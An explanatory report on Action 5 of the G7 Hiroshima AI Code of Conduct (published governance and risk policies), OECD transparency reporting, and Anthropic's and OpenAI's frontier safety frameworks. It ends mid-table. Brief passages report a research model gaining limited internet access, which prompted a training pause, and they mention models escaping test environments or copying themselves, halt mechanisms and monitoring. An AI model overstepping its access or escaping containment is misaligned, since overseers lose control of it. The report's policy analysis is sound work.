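# Action 5 of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct: published AI governance and risk management policies

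## What action 5 asks of AI developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* ("the Code"), issued on 30 October 2023, is a set of voluntary guidelines for developers of the most powerful AI systems. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. Action 5, one of the Code's eleven actions, covers a developer's standing written policies for governing its AI work and managing the risks, and the publication of those policies.

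### Origin and status

The Code began with the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The leaders announced talks on the responsible use of generative AI, with a working group on problems such as copyright and disinformation, according to the Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023). On 7 September, the G7's digital ministers (2023) endorsed a survey of the technology's risks and opportunities by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that does policy research for its mostly wealthy member countries. The Code was finished within eight weeks. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed it and called on developers to commit to applying it.

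The G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles on the same day as the Code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) explain in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that each of the Code's actions takes up one principle and adds more specific instructions. The Code applies to "advanced AI systems", which the G7 describes only as the most advanced foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and generative AI systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suspect that the G7 kept the definition loose to leave room for later technology. As a result, readers can't tell from the text which models the Code covers, since it contains no test such as the amount of computing power used in training.

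The preamble describes the Code as voluntary guidance and a "living document", open to revision. It lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way and asks organizations to follow them while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the same clause in the guiding principles to mean that the principles are a stopgap.

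Although the Code was a stopgap, its eleven actions still underlie the OECD reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire about the Code that the OECD revised in 2026 (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*). In October 2026 the G7's digital ministers again used the Hiroshima process as a foundation, this time for talks on the security of frontier models (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

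### The clauses of action 5

Action 5 consists of a one-sentence heading and four short paragraphs. According to the heading, organizations should "develop, implement and disclose" their policies, so a company with a good policy still falls short if it ignores the policy or keeps it private. The paragraphs set out what the policies should contain, with some qualifications much stronger than others.

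| What an organization should do | How the text qualifies it |
|---|---|
| Set up organizational mechanisms to develop, disclose and implement the policies | The mechanisms should be "appropriate" |
| Have processes to identify, assess, prevent and address risks | "Where feasible" throughout the AI lifecycle |
| Disclose privacy policies covering personal data, user prompts and system outputs | "Where appropriate" |
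| Establish and disclose AI governance policies and the mechanisms behind them | "Expected", in accordance with a risk-based approach |
| Apply a risk management framework across the AI lifecycle | "As appropriate and relevant" |
| Update the policies | "Regularly", with no interval |
| Train staff in their duties and in the organization's risk management practices | No qualification |

The fourth sentence is the firmest. It says organizations are "expected to establish and disclose" their governance policies, and the word "expected" occurs nowhere else in the Code. Elsewhere the G7 mostly writes that organizations "should" do something, or encourages them to do it. An expectation in a voluntary text is not a duty, but a company that stays silent about its governance still departs from the Code. The sentence ends with a phrase about a risk-based approach, which may describe only how a company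 carries out its policies or may also govern how much of them it discloses. On the second reading, a developer that rates its own systems as low-risk could publish less.

The same sentence covers organizational mechanisms as well as policies. A company's policy might be to assess every model before release. The mechanism is whatever makes that happen, such as a committee that can delay a launch or an executive who must sign the assessment. These examples are illustrative, as the text mentions only "accountability and governance processes". Outsiders who know the mechanism can ask whether the committee met, whereas the policy alone gives them little to ask about.

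The wording on privacy is weaker, because the G7 asks developers to disclose their privacy policies only "where appropriate" and lets each company judge what is appropriate. The clause is usefully specific about what these policies should cover, naming user prompts (the text people type into a system) and the system's outputs as well as personal data. People put medical histories and confidential business documents into prompts, so a developer's rules for storing and reusing them matter. Sanchez-Graells criticises action 11, on personal data and intellectual property, for presenting existing legal requirements as soft commitments. The same objection applies here, at least in jurisdictions whose data protection law already obliges companies to publish privacy notices.

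A "risk management framework" is a structured procedure for finding risks, rating them, treating them and checking them again later. The G7 does not prescribe a particular framework, but Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that a future version of the Code could draw on established ones, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The framework should apply across the lifecycle, which the preamble defines as design, development, deployment and use, so a policy that starts only at launch is too narrow.

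The clause on staff states without qualification that organizations should have policies, procedures and training so that employees know their duties. This is the part of action 5 that outsiders can least observe, because the G7 does not ask companies to publish training materials or attendance.

### The risk-based approach

The phrase "risk-based approach" occurs three times in action 5 and twice in the preamble. It means matching the strength of measures to the size of the risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned goods. If the model is less accurate on darker skin, the hospital's patients may be harmed. If fraudsters learn to fool the model, the retailer loses money. A risk-based policy would have the hospital test accuracy across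 skin tones before using the model and keep a doctor involved in the decision. The retailer could reasonably rely on spot checks and a limit on automatic refunds.

The difficulty is that the Code has no risk tiers, so developers have to rank the risks themselves. The European Union's AI Act, which is also risk-based, sorts uses into tiers by law. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), the Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict requirements on others in fields like employment, education and law enforcement. Sanchez-Graells points out that the G7 gives no method for assessing risks or sorting them into levels, although every action depends on doing so. Two developers with similar models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what their policies need to contain, and both could describe the result as risk-based.

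### How action 5 differs from actions 1, 3 and 6

Several other actions deal with risk, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Action 1 covers the testing itself, both internal and independent external, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Under this action, organizations should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development. It also contains the Code's list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and discrimination; disinformation and other threats to democratic values; and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field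 of activity. Action 5 refers only to "the range of risks associated with AI systems".

Action 3 covers publishing test results. It calls for a transparency report on every significant new release, with details of the evaluations, the system's limitations and the results of red-teaming. Action 6, on physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats, covers protecting the model from theft. It specifically mentions the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy.

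Action 5 covers the rules in place before a model is tested: who receives the findings, who decides what happens next, by what procedure, and where the public can read about it. It concerns the standing policy, not the results for one model. Action 5 mainly adds disclosure to action 1. Sanchez-Graells describes this relation well, calling action 1 the inward-looking layer of governance and action 5 the outward-looking layer that makes it visible, though the distinction is slightly too neat because action 5 also covers staff training and internal mechanisms.

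### What the text leaves out

In the case of the biological weapon, a developer could fully comply with action 5 and still release the model. The text sets no capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary) and prescribes no response to a dangerous finding. The closest thing to a red line is in the preamble, where the G7 writes that organizations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 does not define "substantial" or specify who decides whether a risk qualifies.

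Thresholds of this kind are central to a different sort of document, the frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It typically sets capability thresholds and the safeguards the developer promises to have in place when a model reaches them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 issued the Code, so the drafters could have drawn on the idea.

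Action 5 also sets no deadline for publishing a first policy or updating it. There are no penalties, and nobody has the task of verifying that a company follows the policy it publishes. Action 1 provides for independent testers, but they examine systems, not policies. The preamble encourages organizations to set up "self-assessment mechanisms".

The Code also has no procedure for signing. Its preamble says that organizations "may endorse" it, without saying how. According to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), companies had not acceded to the Code in the way they had to national commitments. By the end of 2024, none of the companies behind the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges from the Seoul summit of May 2024, had explicitly endorsed or signed the Code, according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). Anthropic had come close in November 2023, when it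 stated that it supported the Code and that the Code would inform its practices, as Christodorescu and colleagues report. But outsiders can't tell from a statement of support which promises a company has accepted or when they took effect.

AI companies are generally willing to sign voluntary texts. Sixteen signed the commitments that the White House sought from 2023 on. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on human-centred AI in December 2026.

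### For and against an open text

The main argument for leaving so much open is that a stricter text would have won less support. Sanchez-Graells thought it striking that the EU and the UK could both support the Code in 2023, when the EU was finishing a comprehensive AI law and the UK was avoiding one. Habuka and Socol de la Osa see value in that common ground because most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and compatible rules would spare them from repeating the same compliance work. They add that "soft law" of this kind can have effects without enforcement: companies may refer to it in contracts, courts may consider it when deciding liability, and legislators may borrow from it.

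The Code also has to suit very different organizations, because the G7 addresses it to universities, civil society groups and public bodies as well as companies. Requiring every developer to have a board-level safety committee would make sense for a firm with thousands of employees but not for a university laboratory. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures in general also have the advantage of letting companies try different ways of meeting a commitment instead of concentrating on legal risk.

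However, even sympathetic readers find the text too vague to follow. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 report by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged the eleven actions "too vague" for developers to subscribe to or implement without further specification. The Japanese government, which had led the Hiroshima process, supported the report. Habuka and Socol de la Osa reach much the same verdict and would add risk categories, certification and common audit procedures.

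Wang and colleagues' study shows how vague wording makes commitments hard to check. They wanted to assess whether the sixteen companies had kept their promises to the White House, but the wording gave them no way to decide, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. The companies scored 53% on average, and only 17% on the security of model weights. Because the researchers counted only public evidence, a company with a low score may have acted without disclosing it. Action 5 reduces this problem by asking companies to publish their policies, whereas most of the White House text did not require them to publish anything. But anyone checking compliance with action 5 would still have to decide what "appropriate", "feasible" and "regularly" mean.

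The G7 could have asked each organization to choose and publish its own threshold, review date and responsible officer. That would have left the substance to the developer and still given outsiders something definite to check. The case for openness explains why the G7 did not impose one threshold or committee structure on everybody, but not why it did not make this request. The G7 did promise in the preamble to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" that would help organizations "stay accountable", and it turned to the OECD to build them.

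## How companies report on action 5 to the OECD

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the Code, and the OECD produced a questionnaire. After a pilot that summer, the OECD opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025. An organization answers 39 questions about how it applies the Code, and the OECD posts the answers on its website. Seventeen organizations helped to develop the questions, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP [Hiroshima AI Process] Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). They included many of the developers that the G7 hoped would answer, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

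### Who may report, and what the OECD checks

The scheme is open to organizations that use AI as well as those that develop it. The first round included a Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten employees. Organizations had to be based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body), or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule left out 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

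The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organization to answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. However, when the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it said that organizations are "invited" to update their reports annually.

OECD staff check that the reporting organization is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true or adequate. The OECD says on its register, *Browse Reports*, that it publishes submissions without screening or redacting them and that a listing does not certify compliance with the Code. A company's description of its governance can therefore appear on an official website, under a G7 brand, without anyone outside the company having verified it.

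The rules include one sanction, which allows the OECD to delist an organization that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its own report. For example, a company that describes a review committee and then bypasses it could be delisted. But the OECD does not verify the reports, so someone else would have to discover the breach, and the rules provide no procedure for outsiders to report one.

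### The questions that match action 5

The OECD's 2025 questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections, each labelled with the actions it covers. The labels of section 3, on transparency, and section 4, on organizational governance, include action 5. Five questions in those sections correspond closely to the text of action 5.

| Question | What the OECD asks | Matching part of action 5 |
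|---|---|---|
| 3c | Does the organization disclose privacy policies on personal data, user prompts "and/or" outputs? | Privacy policies |
| 4a | How has it embedded AI risk management in its governance framework, and when does it update its policies? | Governance policies, mechanisms and updates |
| 4b | Does it train relevant staff in these policies and practices, and how? | Staff training |
| 4c | Does it communicate its risk management policies to users "and/or" the public, and how? | Disclosure |
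| 4h | Does it use international technical standards or best practices for these policies? | Choice of risk management framework |

Two of the OECD's questions are less demanding than the Code. Because of the "and/or" in 3c, a company could answer yes with a policy that covers personal data but not prompts. In 4c, the OECD asks whether a company "communicates" its policies, whereas the G7 expects companies to disclose them. A blog post summarizing a policy would count as communication even if the policy itself stayed private.

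In question 4a, the OECD asks companies when and under what circumstances they update their policies, which improves on the Code's "regularly". A precise answer would give outsiders a date or a triggering event to check.

None of the five questions covers whether the company has followed its policies, for example how many launches a review body delayed. Question 2a, about handling risks across the AI lifecycle, is also relevant to action 5, but its section label omits action 5, so a reader who consults only sections 3 and 4 will miss it.

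### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same three questions

The OECD published reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 April 2025. Both companies already had frontier safety frameworks, so they had similar policies to describe, but they answered very differently. The table summarizes the answers to 4a, 4b and 4c in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The Transparency Hub in Anthropic's answers is a set of web pages where the company collects its disclosures and voluntary commitments.

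| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 4a: governance and updates | A group of senior leaders reviews safety evaluations before significant launches and makes recommendations to management. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees risk decisions. A joint board with Microsoft reviews launches "in certain circumstances". OpenAI "regularly iterates" on other policies. | Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission written into its legal form. For the rest, it refers readers to the Responsible Scaling Policy section of its Transparency Hub. |
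| 4b: staff training | New hires learn about security, privacy and acceptable use. All staff take annual refreshers, and guidance documents turn policy into steps for product teams. | All staff receive security and privacy training, and acknowledge those policies on joining and every year. All learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy on joining, with updates at company meetings. |
| 4c: public communication | OpenAI communicates "selected" practices through public policies, system cards (reports on a model's tests and limits) and blog posts. It publishes risk management policies, such as the Preparedness Framework, "where feasible and appropriate". | Anthropic refers readers to the same section of the hub, which links to the policy itself. |

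OpenAI identifies its governance bodies in its answer to question 4a, as action 5 intends, but doesn't explain who can stop a release. If the senior leaders only make recommendations, the decision presumably rests with management. OpenAI also doesn't specify when a launch must go before the joint board. It repeats the Code's vague word "regularly", although the OECD had asked for more detail.

Anthropic's answer to question 4a contains almost nothing about how the company manages risk. Its legal form gives little indication of who reviews a model or when the policy changes. The answer links to a long, detailed policy that covers all of this, so someone who reads the whole policy may learn more from Anthropic than from OpenAI.

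Anthropic is more informative than OpenAI about staff training. It states that every employee learns about the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI mentions training in "governance and risk frameworks" but doesn't name the Preparedness Framework, and the topics it lists for new hires are security, privacy and acceptable use. Neither company reports how long the training lasts or whether it tests what employees remember.

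OpenAI's wording on 4c matters most for action 5. It contains two qualifiers that the G7 used elsewhere in the action, but not for the disclosure of governance policies. By applying them to its risk management policies, OpenAI claimed more discretion over what to publish than action 5 gives it. OpenAI did publish the Preparedness Framework, but its answer does not show whether it has other policies that it considered inappropriate to release.

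The answers on privacy and standards follow the same pattern. For question 3c, OpenAI says that its policies cover personal data, prompts and outputs, and lists eight documents and web pages. It gives the concrete facts, such as the deletion of temporary chats after 30 days, in section 2, outside the part labelled for action 5. Anthropic refers readers to its hub and its Privacy Center.

For 4h, OpenAI lists several standards and notes that it was still reviewing ISO/IEC 42001 for "future alignment". Anthropic again refers readers elsewhere, so its answer doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001, although the company reports on its *Voluntary Commitments* page that it has achieved that standard.

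Linking lets a company that reports under several schemes keep one set of pages current instead of maintaining several versions that may contradict each other. However, a linked page can change after the report appears. In a PDF copy of the hub, Anthropic lists three commitments related to its certifications and risk policy, including the G7 Code, while the current web page lists a fourth. This change is harmless, but a company could weaken a policy in the same way without changing its report to the OECD.

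### Two reviews of the first round

Perset and Fialho Esposito reviewed the first 20 submissions for the OECD in September 2025, in *How are AI developers managing risks?* According to the OECD's summary of their findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies were building AI governance into their existing corporate structures, with dedicated teams, specialized committees and board oversight. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced evaluation methods.

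Companies that serve consumers published reports on their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. This is a limitation for action 5, because information in a contract reaches only the client.

The OECD's review is useful for learning what companies say they do, but it can't establish that they do it, because its evidence is the companies' own answers. The OECD also has little reason to be harsh, since it runs the scheme and wants more organizations to join.

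Bogen and colleagues published the second review in January 2026. They were mainly from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. They examined 24 submissions, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of the questionnaire's designers and users. The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group. Respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results can't represent the field as a whole. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had submitted reports.

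Bogen and colleagues found the submissions hard to compare because they varied so much in length, scope and format. They list reports of 9 to 60 pages, with Anthropic's at 10, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. A third of the submissions relied heavily on links. Length is a poor guide to quality, as Anthropic's report shows, but a reader who wants to compare five companies' review procedures has to gather the information from very different documents.

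Companies generally confirmed that they had privacy policies but gave little detail about them, such as how they guard against a model revealing personal information it learned from prompts. The paper attributes this partly to the questions, many of which have the form "Does your organization do X?" and can be answered without describing X. When asked about accountability, companies gave even less detail about who is responsible and how they make sure of it.

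Second, most organizations did not clearly separate practices they had already adopted from those they were planning or piloting. This makes the reports weaker evidence of compliance, because action 5 asks companies to implement their policies as well as write them. A sentence such as "we review models before release" might describe a procedure the company has followed for years or one it plans to introduce.

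Bogen and colleagues suggest more specific prompts for future reports. Companies could explain who has authority to make decisions in high-risk situations, how staff escalate problems, how independent the safety teams are from the product teams, and whether the board has oversight. By this standard, OpenAI's answer to 4a is strong on board oversight but weak on decision-making authority. Bogen and colleagues also want companies to identify any parts of a report that an independent auditor has checked, and to give the auditor's name and findings. Readers would then know which claims deserve more trust, and the OECD's role would not change.

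### Benefits to the companies, and objections to scoring

Reporting is voluntary, and companies do it for different reasons. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organizations to report, seven Japanese and four American, and usually spoke to those who had drafted the answers. Some organizations wanted to show international bodies that they followed emerging norms, or to show regulators that they were ready for new laws. Others wrote for business clients or the general public.

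Many also valued the work of preparing the report. To answer the questions, legal, technical and management teams had to talk to one another and agree on who was responsible for what. Participants told the OECD the same in its own review, and also valued being able to compare practices with other companies. Better coordination between teams is a plausible benefit, and action 5 could bring it even if no outsider read the reports. But the evidence comes from people who chose to take part and had just spent time on the task, and the interviewers did not measure whether any company managed its risks better afterwards.

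The participants were much less happy about being graded. In June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo, and some of those present objected strongly. One worry, which the OECD also recorded, is that a company that admits to gaps in its governance would score worse than one that hides them, and that the safest course would be not to report at all. Ema and colleagues share much of this concern, and warn that companies would start writing their reports to raise their scores and that a single scale would ignore differences between industries and cultures.

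These are good arguments against a league table, particularly one that includes both Microsoft and a preparatory school, but weaker arguments against any comparison at all. Bogen and colleagues point out that reporting does little for the reputation of a company with strong practices if readers can't tell its report from a weaker one. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their shortcomings. A modest alternative would be a factual checklist for companies in the same role, recording, for instance, whether a report names the person who can halt a release. A company could still score well by writing the right sentence, but that sentence would be a specific public claim that an employee or auditor could contradict.

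### Version 2.0 and the reports of 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The OECD also simplified the form to make it easier for small and medium-sized firms, and updated it for newer technology such as AI agents. The companies again helped with the design. Microsoft has said that it contributed to the task force behind version 2.0, IT Brief Australia reported.

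For action 5, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* adds a question about how organizations decide that a risk is unacceptable. They may refer to capability levels, as in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or to the severity of the possible harm. Organizations without formal thresholds may instead describe the policies, decision criteria or governance processes they use for severe risks. The question goes beyond the Code, but the OECD still doesn't require thresholds.

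By the end of May, more than 50 organizations had pledged to report under the new version, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. About 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's register by the end of November. The register then held 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The 2026 reports came from 16 of the 25 organizations that had reported in 2025 and from 19 new ones. Ten of the new organizations were French, perhaps partly because of France's G7 presidency and the launch in Paris. The nine that had not reported again included Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, although all three had pledged to. Amazon's first report dates from 31 October 2025, so its twelve months had only just run out.

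Several leading developers have never appeared on the register, including Meta, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta and Mistral did, however, help develop the original questionnaire. DeepSeek and Alibaba may be absent because of the eligibility rules, since they are Chinese and China is not in the OECD. Those rules don't explain why Meta and xAI are absent, as both are American. Reporting is voluntary, so a company that doesn't take part loses only the listing, and readers learn nothing about its governance from the OECD.

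The register lists new reports from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, all dated 2 October 2026. A fourth American report from that day is listed without a company name. It is probably Google's, because the other unnamed entry, from April 2025, matches the date of Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

The OECD intends to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but had not published its analysis by early December. The register shows which companies reported again, but includes no assessment of whether their answers on governance became more specific.

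## Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks compared with action 5

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists the G7 Code among the commitments related to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so it regards the policy as one way of applying the Code. The hub also lists the Code under cybersecurity, corporate governance and personal data. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which deal with severe risks, appear next to the Code under the RSP but not under personal data.

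The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks that month, while OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023.

### If-then commitments

Frontier safety frameworks are built around if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Ideally it makes the promise before it has such a model, when there is no launch date to protect. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published a few days before the Code, described this approach. Developers would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular measures at each one, and be prepared to pause if those measures were not in place. So at least one G7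 government was promoting thresholds when the G7 left them out of action 5.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The stricter rule makes sense because an unreleased model can still do damage, for example if someone steals it or it escapes its test environment.

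OpenAI also explains in the framework who decides, which it left unclear in its report to the OECD. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them.

The Critical rule was first tested in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The protections included new monitoring, whose computing overhead Constantin (2026) put at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face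 breach*.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the Critical level can still be released. An outsider can check that OpenAI named the level and published an account of its safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic used to make a similar promise in stronger terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

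Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional pledge. For each capability threshold, Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, for instance, it recommends that developers be able to show that even the best-resourced states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and test its safeguards harder. It writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

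In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promises to publish more. It maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Some of the goals are still easy to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, who are paid to find them, by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the goal had a deadline and a measure of success, which action 5 doesn't require.

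Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which describes its models' abilities and its safeguards and assesses whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case on misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, so a reader who disagrees can identify the claim at fault. A list of limitations follows.

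Outside experts must review a Risk Report only when it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't properly assess its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings.

### The argument over ending the pledge

Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

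It still commits Anthropic to delaying development or deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that their models are safe. In that case, it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

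A good objection to this reasoning is that a promise to stop is most valuable when a developer has a lot to lose by stopping, and competition gives it more to lose. If every developer makes its restraint depend on the others, none of them has to go first. Anthropic concedes, too, that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether its conditions apply. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival.

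Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do little good, particularly if less careful companies were close behind. But this argument about what would be best for the world gives outsiders nothing to rely on. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, they could check whether the company had kept a promise, but under version 3 they can mostly check whether it has published its reasoning. In this respect the change brought the RSP closer to action 5, which is also about having a policy and disclosing it.

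A company can be more cautious than its policy requires. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he wants to slow it down. Anthropic explains on its policy page that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the RSP does not require it. It can also end a voluntary pause when it likes.

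### The versions in force

Anthropic revised the RSP four more times between April and July 2026. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Some of the revisions strengthened outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can now request an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Other revisions limited staff access to unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share these with all staff who have regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions.

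OpenAI's current text, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, is older. The company announced it on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported, but it has continued to apply version 2, including to Astra.

OpenAI has described newer practices in other documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, described safeguards during research, internal use and public release. For example, models now train without live internet access, and a central system can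 stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Because that incident, rather than a capability threshold, prompted the pause, a reader of the Preparedness Framework alone could not have predicted it.

### An example: help with a biological weapon

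Suppose that tests suggest a new model could materially help a novice make a biological weapon.

Action 5, which sets no threshold, would let the developer release the model as long as its own published policies allowed it.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have to decide whether the model had reached High in biology, meaning it could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. If so, OpenAI could not deploy the model until it had sufficiently minimized the risk. The Safety Advisory Group would recommend safeguards and OpenAI's leadership would decide. Development could continue unless the model reached Critical, which covers more extreme abilities, such as enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat.

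Under the RSP, Anthropic would compare the results with its threshold for "non-novel" weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security against theft. It also expects to make a convincing case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't guarantee this, because attackers adapt. If the new model were significantly more capable than those Anthropic had already analysed in public, the company would have to publish a risk analysis when it released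 the model.

Both companies would probably install similar filters, but their commitments take different forms. OpenAI makes adequate safeguards a condition of release, whereas Anthropic lists protections that it will keep in place. At each company, its own employees interpret ambiguous test results.

### Where the documents differ

The table compares action 5 with the RSP (version 3.4) and the Preparedness Framework (version 2).

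| | Action 5 | RSP | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
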